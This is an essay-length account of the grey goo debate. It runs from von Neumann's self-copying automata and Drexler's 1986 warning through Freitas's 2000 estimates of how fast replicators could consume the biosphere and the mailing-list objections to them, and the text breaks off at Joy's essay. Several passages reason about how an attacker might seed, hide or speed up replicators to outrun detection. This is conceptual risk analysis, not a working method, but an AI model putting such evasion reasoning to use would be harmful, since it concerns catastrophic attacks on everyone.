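# The accidental grey goo debate: can runaway replication happen without being built in?

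## Machines that copy themselves, and Drexler's 1986 warning

Grey goo is a hypothetical catastrophe in which tiny machines turn living matter into copies of themselves until little else is left. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the term in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book about molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of making products by mechanically positioning molecules. Nobody has yet achieved molecular manufacturing as a general technology or built a machine that could cause grey goo. The debate is over whether anyone could end up with such a machine without meaning to.

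A replicator is anything that makes working copies of itself, given suitable surroundings. Most of the argument is about what surroundings it needs. A free-range replicator, a term from a 2004 paper by Drexler and the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, can find materials and energy in unprepared surroundings, as a bacterium in a pond does. Grey goo needs free-range replicators, and it could happen by accident in more than one way. Engineers might build a free-range replicator on purpose and then lose control of it, or they might build a more limited machine that gains the missing abilities through a fault or a run of copying errors. A rule against building free-range replicators would prevent the first kind of accident, but it would be little use if limited machines can become free-range on their own. The underlying question is therefore whether runaway replication has to be built deliberately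 or can happen by accident. People have since asked the same question about computer programs and about AI systems that have no goals.

### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine self-copying in a symposium paper in September 1948 and five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He died in 1957 without finishing the book he had promised. Arthur Burks reconstructed the lectures from a typescript full of gaps and published them, with a later manuscript, as von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

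Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations some lines become more complicated. A factory, however, is normally more complicated than the things it makes, so in a chain of machines making machines, each should be simpler than the last. Von Neumann was looking for a threshold of complexity above which machines could do what organisms do, according to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university notes on the theory.

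He imagined a machine floating in a large container among a practically unlimited supply of elementary parts, which it picks up and joins together. He admitted that choosing the parts was a matter of common sense. Parts as capable as living things would already have the abilities he was trying to explain, and starting from single atoms would add too much chemistry to the problem.

The machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description stored on a tape, as the historical chapter *From Idea to Reality* explains. The constructor can read a coded description of any machine and build that machine. The copier duplicates a tape without interpreting it, and the controller runs the other two in the right order. If the tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, the constructor builds a new set of all three. The copier then duplicates the tape, the duplicate goes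 into the new machine, and the new machine starts up. The nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), add that the original model kept two sets of instructions, one for building and one for copying, and that the second set is not logically necessary.

The machine must both follow the description on its tape and copy it. If it only followed the description, its offspring would be complete except for the tape and could build nothing, so the line would end there. If it only copied, it would produce nothing but tapes. Copying the tape without interpreting the marks also avoids an infinite regress, because a tape that included a description of itself would need a description of that description, and so on.

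Living cells turned out to work on the same plan. They read DNA to make proteins, and they also copy it whole. In an interview on the video archive Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner compared von Neumann's parts with those of the cell one by one. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quotes him insisting elsewhere that the code holds only a description of the executive function, "not the function itself".

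An accidental error in copying a machine's tape passes to all its descendants, while an error in building its body affects only that machine. Von Neumann wanted machines that could inherit mutations, because their descendants might grow complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems. He therefore set aside crystal growth as a trivial sort of self-copying.

His design was far from anything that could get loose, though. It didn't account for fuel or energy, and the machine couldn't repair itself. In the version he worked out in most detail, on a grid of squares, one machine and its tape would fill about 200,000 squares, and no computer ran even a simplified form until 1995. Above all, a container stocked with ready-made parts is about as well prepared as surroundings can be. Von Neumann himself thought it meaningless to call an automaton good or bad without saying what surroundings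 it operates in.

He said less about how a first replicator might come to exist. In 1949, talking about the origin of life, he remarked that organisms are extremely improbable assemblies, but "if by any peculiar accident there should ever be one of them" there will soon be many, at least in a reasonable milieu. The remark contains both the fear of grey goo, that a single accident might be enough, and its main qualification, that the replicator would need a suitable environment.

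### Dyson's lecture of 1972

Others soon proposed self-copying machines that would work outside a container. In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore proposed "artificial living plants" in *Scientific American*. They would sit on the seashore, take materials from air, water and soil and energy from sunlight, and multiply until people harvested them for profit. In later terminology, they were free-range replicators by design.

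The physicist Freeman Dyson discussed self-reproducing machines in *The World, The Flesh and the Devil*, a lecture at Birkbeck College, London, on 16 May 1972. He defined them as machines made of metal and computers that can multiply and organise themselves as living organisms do. He expected engineers of the next century to build and program a single "egg" machine, which with its progeny would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. He thought this would end economic scarcity if used wisely, but called its unwise use "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

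Freitas and Merkle count Dyson as perhaps one of the earliest scientists to voice the worry. Birkbeck first printed the text only for private circulation, and MIT Press reprinted it the next year as an appendix to a volume on extraterrestrial intelligence, according to Impearls (2002), a weblog that republished the lecture with Dyson's permission. Dyson's worry was narrow because he assumed the programs would always remain under human control, so the disaster he described is one that people cause with obedient machines.

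Novelists had gone further, and Freitas and Merkle trace fears of runaway machine life through writers of every decade from the 1910s on. They quote at length from Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), in which a network of automatic factories keeps stripping the land of minerals after a war because the survivors cannot tell it that the war is over. The network has no boundary, although each factory does. The factories gain no new ability, however. Their builders made them able to expand and then lost the means of stopping them.

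### Copying that dies out and copying that runs away

Whether a population of replicators grows depends on its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of working copies that each copy makes before it stops. A population that starts with 100 copies has 100 × R in the next generation, 100 × R × R in the one after that, and 100 × Rⁿ after n generations.

If R = 0.9, an original 100 copies are followed by generations of 90, 81, 73 and so on, and by the fiftieth the expected number is about half a copy. The whole series adds up to 100 / (1 − 0.9), or 1,000 copies including the original 100, before the population dies out. If R = 1.1, the tenth generation has about 260 copies and the fiftieth has about 11,700. This growth is exponential, meaning that each generation is larger than the last by the same factor, and it continues until something in the surroundings pushes R down to 1 or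 below.

A failure is self-limiting if each instance causes fewer than one further instance on average. It may do damage, but it stops by itself. If each instance causes more than one, the failure is self-propagating, so a rise in the average from 0.9 to 1.1 makes a self-limiting failure self-propagating. A fault that ruins one copy in five lowers an average of 1.1 to 0.88, which is self-limiting.

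R does not measure speed, which depends on how long a replicator needs to make one copy (its replication time). A machine that copies itself in minutes will still die out if too few of its copies work, and one that takes a year can in principle fill a continent.

An R above 1 makes a runaway possible but doesn't guarantee one, because chance matters when an accident starts with a single machine. Suppose the number of offspring varies randomly around an average of 1.1, following a Poisson distribution. A line that starts from one copy then dies out about 82 times in 100, because the early copies happen to leave no successors. With 100 copies at the start, extinction by chance is practically impossible.

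R also depends on where the machine is. Suppose a replicator tries to copy itself twice, and each copy requires ten different materials, each with a 90 per cent chance of being found. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so R is roughly 0.7. If even one of the materials does not exist outside the laboratory, R there is zero, however well the machine does everything else.

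### Selection without a goal

We have assumed so far that all copies are identical. If they differ, natural selection can change the makeup of the population, and with it R. Selection needs variation (some copies differ from others), inheritance (copies pass their differences on) and unequal copying (some differences lead to more working copies than others). The machines don't need to have goals, or be capable of having them, for any of this to happen.

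Suppose one copy in a hundred carries an error that raises its R from 1.1 to 1.2. After fifty generations, the altered line makes up, on average, about 44 per cent of the population. It needs no goal to spread this way, because copying itself slightly more often is enough.

The Norwegian-Italian scientist Nils Aall Barricelli tested what such bare conditions could produce, as *From Idea to Reality* recounts. Working by hand on graph paper, he wrote whole numbers in some of the squares of a row. At each step, a number n copied itself into the square n places to one side. When two numbers were due to be copied into the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. The row settled into a stable state, and Barricelli was disappointed that his numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

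He then changed the rule so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number nearby. From 1953 he ran this version at night on the computer of von Neumann's group in Princeton. Clusters of numbers appeared that copied themselves as a unit, competed, and replaced one another over thousands of generations. Some were parasites on others, though Barricelli had written no parasitism into the rule.

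Barricelli's results give some support to the idea of an accident, because selection produced behaviour that nobody had specified. But he supplied the self-copying himself, in a world where every square suited it, and with the simplest rule selection soon stopped producing anything new. Variation, inheritance and unequal copying guarantee some kind of change, but not that a population will arrive at a particular ability, such as digesting leaves.

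If a tame replicator has an R of 0.9 outside its proper surroundings, a leak of 100 copies makes about 900 more before dying out, and each of those is a chance for a copying error. If one copying in a million produces an error that lifts R above 1, the chance of such an error occurring in time is a little under one in a thousand, and the altered copy's line must then survive its own early generations. If the change needs several separate errors, none of which helps without the others, the chance is far smaller. If R is zero, there are no further copies and so no further copying errors. Much therefore depends on how far a given design is from a free-range one, which is an engineering question that the theory of replication cannot settle.

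### The assembler and the grey goo passage

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* applied these ideas at the molecular scale. Its central device is the assembler, a self-contained molecular builder. Freitas and Merkle describe it as a factory smaller than a living cell, with molecular machines mounted on a framework, conveyor belts carrying parts between them, and arms on the outside for building replicas. An assembler of a million atoms could have as many as ten thousand moving parts, averaging about a hundred atoms each.

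Drexler included replication for an economic reason. One assembler is far too small to make anything a person could use, so enormous numbers are needed, and the cheap way to get them is to have assemblers build more assemblers. His showpiece is a rocket engine. Technicians grow assemblers in one vat, give them new instructions, and pump them in a milky fluid into a second vat, an industrial version of von Neumann's container of parts. There the assemblers build the engine from fuel and raw materials carried by the fluid.

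The same chapter, Chapter 4, has the book's best-known calculation. A replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals copies itself in a thousand seconds, the two then make two more, and so on. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there are over 68 billion replicators. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if the chemicals had not run out long before. Popular retellings tend to omit that condition, which matters because these replicators work only on special raw materials that somebody has to supply. When the supply ends, R drops to zero.

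Drexler's warning about nature comes separately, in chapter 11, and concerns a different sort of machine. He describes artificial "plants" with "leaves" no more efficient than the solar cells of the day, which could crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. He also describes tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that "could spread like blowing pollen, replicate swiftly, and reduce the biosphere to dust" within days. He points out that people already have trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies. The machines need not be grey or gooey. He used the name "grey goo" to make a point about value, that replicators able to wipe out life might be superior in an evolutionary sense but less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass.

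The passage argues its point quickly. A solar cell turns more sunlight into usable energy than a leaf does, but a leaf builds and repairs itself and takes few resources to make. Competition between replicators depends on how soon each one recovers the resources used to make a copy. Drexler didn't work this out in the passage or give physical figures for how fast the biosphere would be destroyed, which Freitas tried to do in 2000. Freitas and Merkle also point out that people have always lived among replicators, from horses to viruses, and have managed the risks. That is some comfort, but less if the new replicators would be better at replicating than any people have lived with so far, as Drexler claimed.

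Drexler worried about both accidents and deliberate abuse. He wrote that the grey goo threat made it clear that the world could not risk certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers. The same chapter discusses abuse at length. States might use replicators to make weapons very quickly, or to wage germ warfare with programmable germs. A nuclear arsenal requires rare isotopes and a lot of exotic hardware, whereas a destructive replicator might require only a single speck of ordinary elements. Drexler also discussed precautions, and Freitas and Merkle credit the book with the first discussion of safeguards for developing molecular replicators.

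The grey goo passage compares finished machines with living organisms, but it doesn't explain how a machine that depends on a vat could come to survive in the wild. An assembler that runs on special chemicals would have to gain ways to find food, break it down and get energy before it could compete with a real bacterium, and Drexler described no series of faults that would supply them. In 1986 he had less reason to separate the two kinds of machine, because he pictured the useful one and the dangerous one as similar, both small, self-contained and able to copy themselves. He later came to prefer the nanofactory, a desktop machine with molecular builders fixed in place inside it.

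Drexler's book gives grey goo two paragraphs and a note. *Omni*, a mass-market magazine, picked up the idea in November 1986. The version that spread from there usually had harmless machines somehow becoming able to consume the world.

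## Freitas's estimates of how fast the biosphere could be consumed, 2000

Fourteen years after Drexler's warning, Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to quantify the danger. "Ecophagy" is his word for the consumption of an ecosystem, and "biovorous" means life-eating. Freitas was then a research scientist at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas. His paper appeared in the same month as *Why the future doesn't need us*, the *Wired* essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) that brought the subject to a wide public.

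In the paper, Freitas assumes that a dangerous free-range replicator exists and examines how fast it could work and whether anyone could stop it in time. Only one sentence, in the introduction, gives his view on whether such a machine could arise by accident.

### From one machine to the whole biosphere

Freitas assumes machines made mostly of diamond-like carbon, for which living matter would be the best raw material on the planet. Living matter is about 23 per cent carbon by weight and can be burned for energy, whereas crustal rock contains about 320 parts per million of carbon and very little usable energy. He takes the carbon in the biosphere as 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg, which puts the total biomass at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. If the machines used all the carbon and little else, their mass would be 0.23 times the total biomass, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg, and the remaining biomass would be left as sludge.

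Freitas's calculation starts with the mass of a single replicator. Drexler had designed a molecular arm of 4 million atoms that could make about a million placements a second. Freitas gives his smallest replicator two such arms and a simple computer, and estimates that it needs at least 70 million atoms, which weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, about as much as the smallest living cells. He finds it hard to imagine that anything able to digest every kind of living matter could be much simpler. Two arms working at that rate could place 70 million atoms one at a time in 35 seconds, so his minimum of about 100 seconds per copy leaves some time for the machine's other work.

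The population then grows according to

M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass, M(t) is the mass after t seconds and τ is the replication time. The formula assumes that every new part starts work as soon as it is in place, so the mass grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) in each interval τ. To find how long the biosphere would last, set M(t) equal to the usable mass and solve for t:

t = τ × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) = τ × ln(7 × 10³²) ≈ 76τ

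The conversion takes 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours, if τ is 100 seconds, and 76 seconds if τ is 1 second. Freitas calls the one-second machine "probably unachievable". Its arms would have to move about a hundred times faster, which would produce far more heat, and higher temperatures cause more errors. A force sensor's error rate would rise from 0.2 per cent at 300 K (about room temperature) to 16 per cent at 1,000 K.

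The size of the initial leak has little effect because the conversion time depends on its logarithm. Starting with a million machines instead of one saves only 14 of the 76 time constants. Whether a machine can help with replication before it is finished matters slightly more. If it can't, the mass doubles in each interval instead of growing by a factor of e, and the same conversion takes 109 doublings, or about three hours at 100 seconds each.

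The formula alone is a poor guide to how fast real replicators would spread. Some bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, and 109 doublings at 20 minutes each would take only a day and a half. Bacteria have not consumed the biosphere because each kind can digest only certain foods and needs the right temperature and acidity. Freitas assumes that his replicator has no such restrictions, so most of the paper is about physical limits that would slow down even a machine like that.

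### Distance, scarce elements and regrowth

A population can't consume what it hasn't reached. With N release sites spread evenly over the Earth, Freitas puts the minimum time to cover the globe at roughly

t = √(4πR² / N) / v

where R is the Earth's radius and v is the speed at which the machines travel. Machines that drift on the wind move at about 10 metres a second. From one site they need over 2 million seconds, which he rounds to 30 days. From a hundred sites the time falls to three days, and from a million it falls to 40 minutes. He suggests that aircraft could scatter the seeds, much as they scatter leaflets in wartime, and concludes that distance alone wouldn't prevent a very fast conversion.

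That conclusion holds for an attack, but a laboratory accident would start in one place. However quickly the machines copied themselves, the wind would take about a month to carry them to the other side of the world. Growth would also be slower than exponential, because the machines in the middle would run out of material to consume while those at the edge kept copying themselves.

Scarce elements could slow the machines further. The designs of the time used eight elements, of which sulphur was the most limiting. It made up between 3.65 and 7.98 per cent of the machines by weight, but makes up only about 0.2 per cent of the human body, which Freitas uses as a stand-in for living matter. A machine would have to process up to 41 times its weight of food to collect enough. That would stretch a replication time of 100 seconds to over an hour and the whole conversion from two hours to three and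 a half days. A designer could loosen this limit by choosing materials that need less sulphur.

The biosphere also grows back. Freitas uses estimates of how much carbon forests and oceans take up to calculate that machines would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of global biomass a year just to outpace regrowth. A slow or weak replicator might therefore never deplete the biosphere, even if it could find usable material everywhere.

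In the near term, Freitas worried more about a simple replicator that ate only one uniform, energy-rich material, which would be easier to build than an omnivore. His example lives on tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt, and vehicles would carry it along the roads it was eating. Such a replicator would be free-range without being able to eat everything, but it wouldn't be grey goo, because the world's asphalt weighs only about 0.6 per cent as much as its living matter.

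### Waste heat and the 20 months

The paper's best-known figure comes from heat. Building with molecules wastes energy, and if enough machines work at once they warm the planet.

The Earth receives about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and, at a steady temperature, radiates the same amount. In Freitas's simplified model, it radiates about 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ watts, where T is its surface temperature in kelvins, and sunlight alone keeps the surface at 281 K. The model leaves out greenhouse gases, which make the real Earth warmer. At 285 K the model Earth radiates about 1.85 × 10¹⁷ watts. The difference, about 10¹⁶ watts, is the most waste heat the machines could give off without warming the world by more than 4°C. Freitas takes 4°C as roughly the rise that climatologists would detect immediately.

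He then assumes that the machines waste 100 megajoules (MJ) for each kilogram they convert. For a biomass of 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, that comes to 5 × 10²³ joules, and

5 × 10²³ J / 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ s

which is 19 months, or about 20 in the paper's rounding.

This looks too long even on the paper's own assumptions. The 100 MJ is Drexler's estimate of the energy wasted per kilogram of finished product, and the biosphere could yield only 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of product. Converting the whole biosphere would therefore release 1.2 × 10²³ joules, close to the 10²³ joules that Freitas elsewhere gives for burning it. At 10¹⁶ watts, the conversion would take between four and five months.

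The more serious weakness is that the time shrinks in direct proportion to the waste. These are Freitas's rounded figures for the last doubling of the population, in which the machines consume the second half of the biosphere:

| Energy wasted per kg | World 4°C warmer (285 K) | World at 300 K | World at the boiling point of water (373 K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 20 months | 4 months | 12 days |
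| 10 MJ | 2 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 1 MJ | 6 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |

Drexler thought that 0.1 MJ per kilogram might be possible in theory, with nearly reversible chemical steps. Freitas replies that no known design could achieve this. Even after billions of years of evolution, green plants waste about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and he doubts that early nanotechnology would do much better than natural enzymes.

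The programmer Hal Finney raised objections on a mailing list within weeks. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a vague debate but disputed the 20-month estimate. He argued that physics doesn't limit the machines to 4°C of warming, and that only machines designed to stay hidden would slow down at that point. He also thought it absurd that they could consume the biosphere unnoticed, since people would surely notice the loss of New York before they checked the global temperature.

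The objection is even stronger for accidents. Without a designer, nothing would limit a runaway replicator's heat, and it would keep copying itself at full speed until it ran out of food or became too hot to work. The 4°C is a threshold for detecting such a machine and wouldn't slow it down. Freitas says as much when he adds that faster machines run hotter and so are easier to detect. Easier detection affects when people would find out, but the 20-month figure doesn't show how much time they would then have.

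Freitas also describes a faster case, in which the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds until the world reaches 300 K. By his growth formula, this would take less than two hours, ignoring travel, and convert only 0.001 per cent of the biomass. The machines would then have to slow down, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months. Finney pointed out that this estimate too depends on the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram, which Drexler had estimated for systems whose designers weren't trying to save energy. Anyone building a stealthy machine would try to save energy, and at 10 MJ per kilogram the last 17 doublings would take three weeks.

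Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper and prepared the web version, answered the next day. Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, agreed that the 20-month scenario made no sense as a story and said that the paper was only meant to set limits. On energy, he argued that a machine can be efficient or fast, but he knew of no evidence that it could be both, since near-reversible chemistry has to go slowly. This answers Finney's most extreme suggestion well, that an optimal design might finish in minutes, because the 76-second figure requires arms moving at speeds that waste enormous amounts of heat. It is less convincing against the 10 MJ figure, which is only a few times better than a plant. There, Bradbury relied on his expectation, which nobody could check, that the first machines would be worse than biology.

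Finney then combined the two weak points. Suppose an attacker spreads seeds so widely that the machines begin growing in billions of places at once, and they don't slow down until the surface reaches the boiling point of water. By his reckoning, the waste heat at that point is about 70 times the heat at the 4°C threshold. That is only six or seven doublings, or about ten minutes. (Less rounding gives a factor nearer 40, and one doubling fewer.)

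Finney's figure of ten minutes is too short, because the temperature equation gives the temperature at which heat gained and heat lost balance, and reaching that temperature takes time. Freitas puts the combined heat capacity of the living matter and machines at about 2 × 10¹⁹ joules per degree. Even if no heat escaped, the machines would need well over an hour at the higher power to heat all of it from 285 K to boiling, though an hour or two would help the defenders no more than ten minutes would.

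Bradbury replied that growth could never be so even, because deserts, polar regions and the deep sea have too little food or energy, and hot spots would therefore show up elsewhere. He also wanted a worldwide network of briefcase-sized instruments to sample air and water, which would detect chemical by-products well before the planet had warmed by 4°C. An unsigned rejoinder of 15 May, evidently by Finney, answered that an attacker could aim the seeds at the fertile regions, and that weapons that could handle a few hundred hot spots would be useless against a billion. It added that better sensors help little against exponential growth, since machines that are easy to detect at one moment would have been undetectable an hour earlier.

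Bradbury meant his satellites mainly to detect accidental releases and mutations, which would usually begin at a single point. Finney's strongest case depends on an attacker having a fleet of aircraft or months to spread dust. Neither showed that one accidental leak would outrun a working satellite system, though nobody had built such a system.

### Plankton, lichens and dust

Freitas also considers replicators that first multiply on something other than living matter and attack it later.

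"Grey plankton" would grow on the seabed. Methane frozen into the continental margins contains 1–2 × 10¹⁶ kg of carbon, and dissolved carbon dioxide contains another 3.8 × 10¹⁶ kg, far more than the biosphere holds. Machines could combine the two gases to get free carbon, and a huge population could later move onto land. But the reaction yields only 0.5 MJ per kilogram of carbon, against the 100 MJ Freitas assumes the machines waste in building. They would need a better energy source, and he suggests they might bring oxygen down from the surface in tiny pressurised tanks. He calculates that thermometers near the sea floor could detect about 20,000 tonnes of machines worldwide, before they had used a billionth of the ocean's carbon.

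"Grey lichens" would live on bare rock, run on sunlight and be made of silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium and oxygen. If they covered all the land and captured sunlight with 30 per cent efficiency, they could build at most 6 × 10⁷ kg a second, and would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things. Regular sampling of soil and rock should find them well before then. Freitas describes their final attack on living things as the work of a malicious programmer, so this scenario isn't an accident.

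Freitas writes in the abstract that "all ecophagic scenarios examined appear to permit early detection by vigilant monitoring". The hardest test of this claim is the paper's "grey dust" scenario.

Grey dust consists of airborne replicators, or "aerovores", that live on air and sunlight. They would have to be made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Freitas considers this very difficult but possible in theory. Carbon, which they would get from carbon dioxide, is the scarce ingredient. Smaller machines copy themselves faster because they have more surface for their weight, but ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds, and a very small machine has no room for a shield. Freitas settles on a radius of 275 nanometres, most of it graphite shielding, and a replication time of about 2,750 seconds, or 46 minutes.

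Starting from one machine, the dust would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days. The warning time follows directly from the growth formula. To go from 1 per cent to 100 per cent, the population must grow a hundredfold, which takes

τ × ln(100) = 2,750 × 4.6 ≈ 12,700 s

or about three and a half hours. Freitas chooses 1 per cent because instruments of the time could detect a change of that size in sunlight.

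Freitas proposes catching the dust with a net around the Earth. A million launch sites would each send up 88 kg of tiny robots, which would hold a fine mesh and carry the dust down through the atmosphere. One sweep would take about 24 hours, assuming the robots were already built and waiting at every site, but the defenders would have only three and a half hours' notice.

Freitas has some answers to this. Dust monitors better than those in microchip factories might detect the machines at less than a hundred-millionth of their final mass. By the same formula that gives about 14 hours, which is still less than one sweep. A net with 10,000 times as much mesh could filter the whole atmosphere in about 15 minutes. The best of his answers is that the dust has a natural brake. Once it covers the sky, new machines only shade old ones, so growth stops being exponential and the remaining carbon in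 the air would last another 72 days. The defenders could catch up in that time, although they would be working under a darkened sky. (The darkness wouldn't be total. Machines scattered at random would overlap, and a layer of that thickness would still let through about a third of the light.)

Finney called grey dust "an amazingly virulent threat", but thought the machine might be impossible because most designs of any size needed other elements. If it was possible, the net didn't look promising to him, because defenders would also have to clear the lungs of every animal, and a single machine left behind could restart the replication. Freitas had estimated that about 10¹⁶ aerovores would be inside insects when 1 per cent of sunlight is blocked, and around 10,000 in each person's lungs. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected to the radiation figures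 because Freitas lets a single broken bond disable a machine. That assumption is cautious when the aim is to show that such machines could work, but not when it is to show how slow they must be. A tougher machine would need less shielding, so it could be smaller and copy itself faster, which would shorten the warning time in proportion.

The claim that early detection is always possible therefore fails for grey dust, if "early" means early enough to act. The claim is more plausible for accidents, because the two-day figure leaves out the time the dust needs to spread, and the wind would take about a month to spread it from a single release. People would see a growing patch of dark sky long before the dust covered the whole world, though the patch could be very large by the time anyone had a net ready.

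### The defensive shield

The fourth scenario is an attack designed to kill. Freitas expects the attacker's machines to spread and multiply quietly at first, then stop copying and start destroying. Defenders should catch them in the first phase, when he thinks the odds are good because the defenders can build their robots in advance, those robots don't have to spend effort copying themselves, and breaking a complicated machine is easier than making one. By his rule, if a defender takes a time t to find and destroy one replicator, and a replicator takes a time τ to copy itself, the defenders can hold the population steady when their total mass is at least t/τ times the replicators'. If t is 10 seconds and τ is 100 seconds, one tonne of defenders can hold back ten tonnes of replicators. At that ratio the defenders lower the reproduction number to 1, and any further effort pushes it below 1.

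Finding the replicators takes the most resources. Freitas calculates that checking every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth once a year, at 100 seconds per cell, would require 10²¹ monitoring robots. Together they would take up only about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, around 0.1 per cent of human power generation at the time.

Finney objected that a system that enters every cell on the planet would be one of the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, whereas the replicators it fights are supposedly so crude that they waste more energy than grass. He wrote that grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" by the time anyone had built the shield. He also accused the paper of treating detection as the hard part and taking defence more or less for granted.

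Bradbury answered that the shield would begin with existing instruments that measure heat and gases, and become more sophisticated as the threat did. In another message, he compared the robots to the immune system, which easily defeats a single bacterium but struggles against a large injection of them. He argued that the outcome would therefore depend on how many defenders could gather at the site and how soon. Leitl (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that satellites can detect only what is in their line of sight, and that the machines would probably spread undetected before doing anything that produced much heat. Yudkowsky argued that people control every byte of a computer's memory and still can't keep intruders out, so he saw little reason to expect better security in the physical world.

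Freitas is vague about timing, which matters a great deal here. He assumes that defenders and attackers have technology of similar quality. That could well be true in the long run, but the first dangerous replicator could appear before the first adequate shield. As a fallback, Bradbury suggested cruder ways to contain an outbreak, including lines of radioactive waste and, as a last resort, nuclear weapons.

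Freitas and Merkle report that Bill Joy responded to the paper late in 2000 by calling any such shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". They replied in 2004 that research on replicators would continue somewhere whatever the law said, so blocking work on defences would only leave people exposed when somebody launched an attack. They add that in late 2003 Joy came to support giving "the good guys a head start".

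That reply explains why people might want a shield, but doesn't show that one would be safe. Freitas partly addresses this in the 2000 paper, where he wanted defenders that ideally could not copy themselves. A shield made of such defenders could not become grey goo, even if some were faulty. But 10²¹ robots with access to every cell and programmed to destroy intruders could still do terrible damage if they all misidentified intruders in the same way. Freitas lists methods of telling friend from foe among the subjects that still needed research.

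### Accident and the moratorium

The estimates don't cover how likely it is that anyone will have such a machine. Schirrmacher (2000), one of the publishers of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, observed in *Beyond 2001*, an article on the website Edge, that the paper's long calculations described the signs of runaway copying and what people could do about it, and weren't meant to show whether nanorobots were feasible.

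Freitas quotes Drexler's 1986 remark that grey goo could stem from a simple laboratory accident, but disagrees, arguing that machines able to consume the biosphere are "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". He argues that such a machine would be hard to build and would have to meet many complicated requirements at once. In his view, it could come only from a long and deliberate effort, or from deliberate experiments aimed at creating general-purpose artificial life, "perhaps by employing genetic algorithms".

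Freitas's paper estimates how many insects there are and how much air they hold, but it gives no probability for a controlled replicator becoming a runaway one and doesn't list the steps by which that could happen. His argument rests on how hard such a replicator is to design. This is reasonable, since a random fault in a simpler machine would be very unlikely to supply every ability his replicator needs.

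Freitas gives the exception for genetic algorithms only half a sentence, but it is important. A genetic algorithm makes many variants of a design, keeps the ones that do best, varies those, and repeats. The experimenter chooses the test but not the designs that pass it, much as Barricelli got parasites without writing any into his rule. Someone who deliberately bred physical machines to forage for themselves might therefore accidentally cause a catastrophe by producing a better forager than anyone wanted. So Freitas more or less rules out a harmless factory machine going wrong, but leaves open the possibility that researchers breed free-range replicators on purpose and lose control of them.

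In the mailing-list discussion, Bradbury similarly distinguished machines that evolve naturally from machines designed to avoid detection. He thought the first kind would face much the same constraints as existing organisms. A carbon machine, for example, would have trouble growing in a desert. He took the ability to use several quite different chemistries as a sign that somebody had created the replicator.

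Freitas's first policy proposal is an immediate international moratorium on artificial-life experiments in non-biological hardware, where artificial life means "autonomous foraging replicators". Molecular manufacturing in general could continue. He points to safer ways of using replication, such as the broadcast architecture, in which machines receive their instructions from outside instead of carrying them. He exempts biological work because the guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health already covered it, and software simulations because he considers them essential preparatory work.

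As a defence, he also proposed that geostationary satellites continuously monitor the Earth's surface in infrared for artificial hot spots, perhaps as an extension of the systems then planned for studying climate. He recommended a long-term research programme to simulate attacks, develop countermeasures, and eventually sample land, sea and air directly for replicators.

Yudkowsky, who commented on an earlier version of the paper, opposed asking for a moratorium so soon. He feared that it would cause a media storm and a ban on all nanotechnology, and preferred voluntary guidelines from the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology. Bradbury thought a general ban would fail anyway, because nobody can control a technology that needs only small equipment and common materials. Freitas kept to the narrower version, which he and Merkle restated in 2004 as a ban on the most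 dangerous kinds of manufacturing system, with lighter regulation for the safe ones. They admitted that such a ban would not stop everyone.

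## Public alarm and the dispute over feasibility, 2000–2004

In his *Wired* essay, which reached far more people than Freitas's paper, Joy reprinted Drexler's warning about grey goo from a 14-year-old book and asked scientists to give up whole lines of research. He was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, so readers could hardly dismiss him as an enemy of technology. By 2004, a Nobel laureate, the heir to the British throne and Britain's national academy of science had joined the debate.

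### Joy's case for giving up research

Joy had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and found it calming, because it made progress look inevitable. Physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from individual molecules was now practical. Joy reread the book and realised how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

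Joy's main argument was that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ in kind from older technologies, such as bombs, because their products can copy themselves. He also expected them to require only knowledge, unlike nuclear weapons, so that a small group could do damage that once only a state could do.

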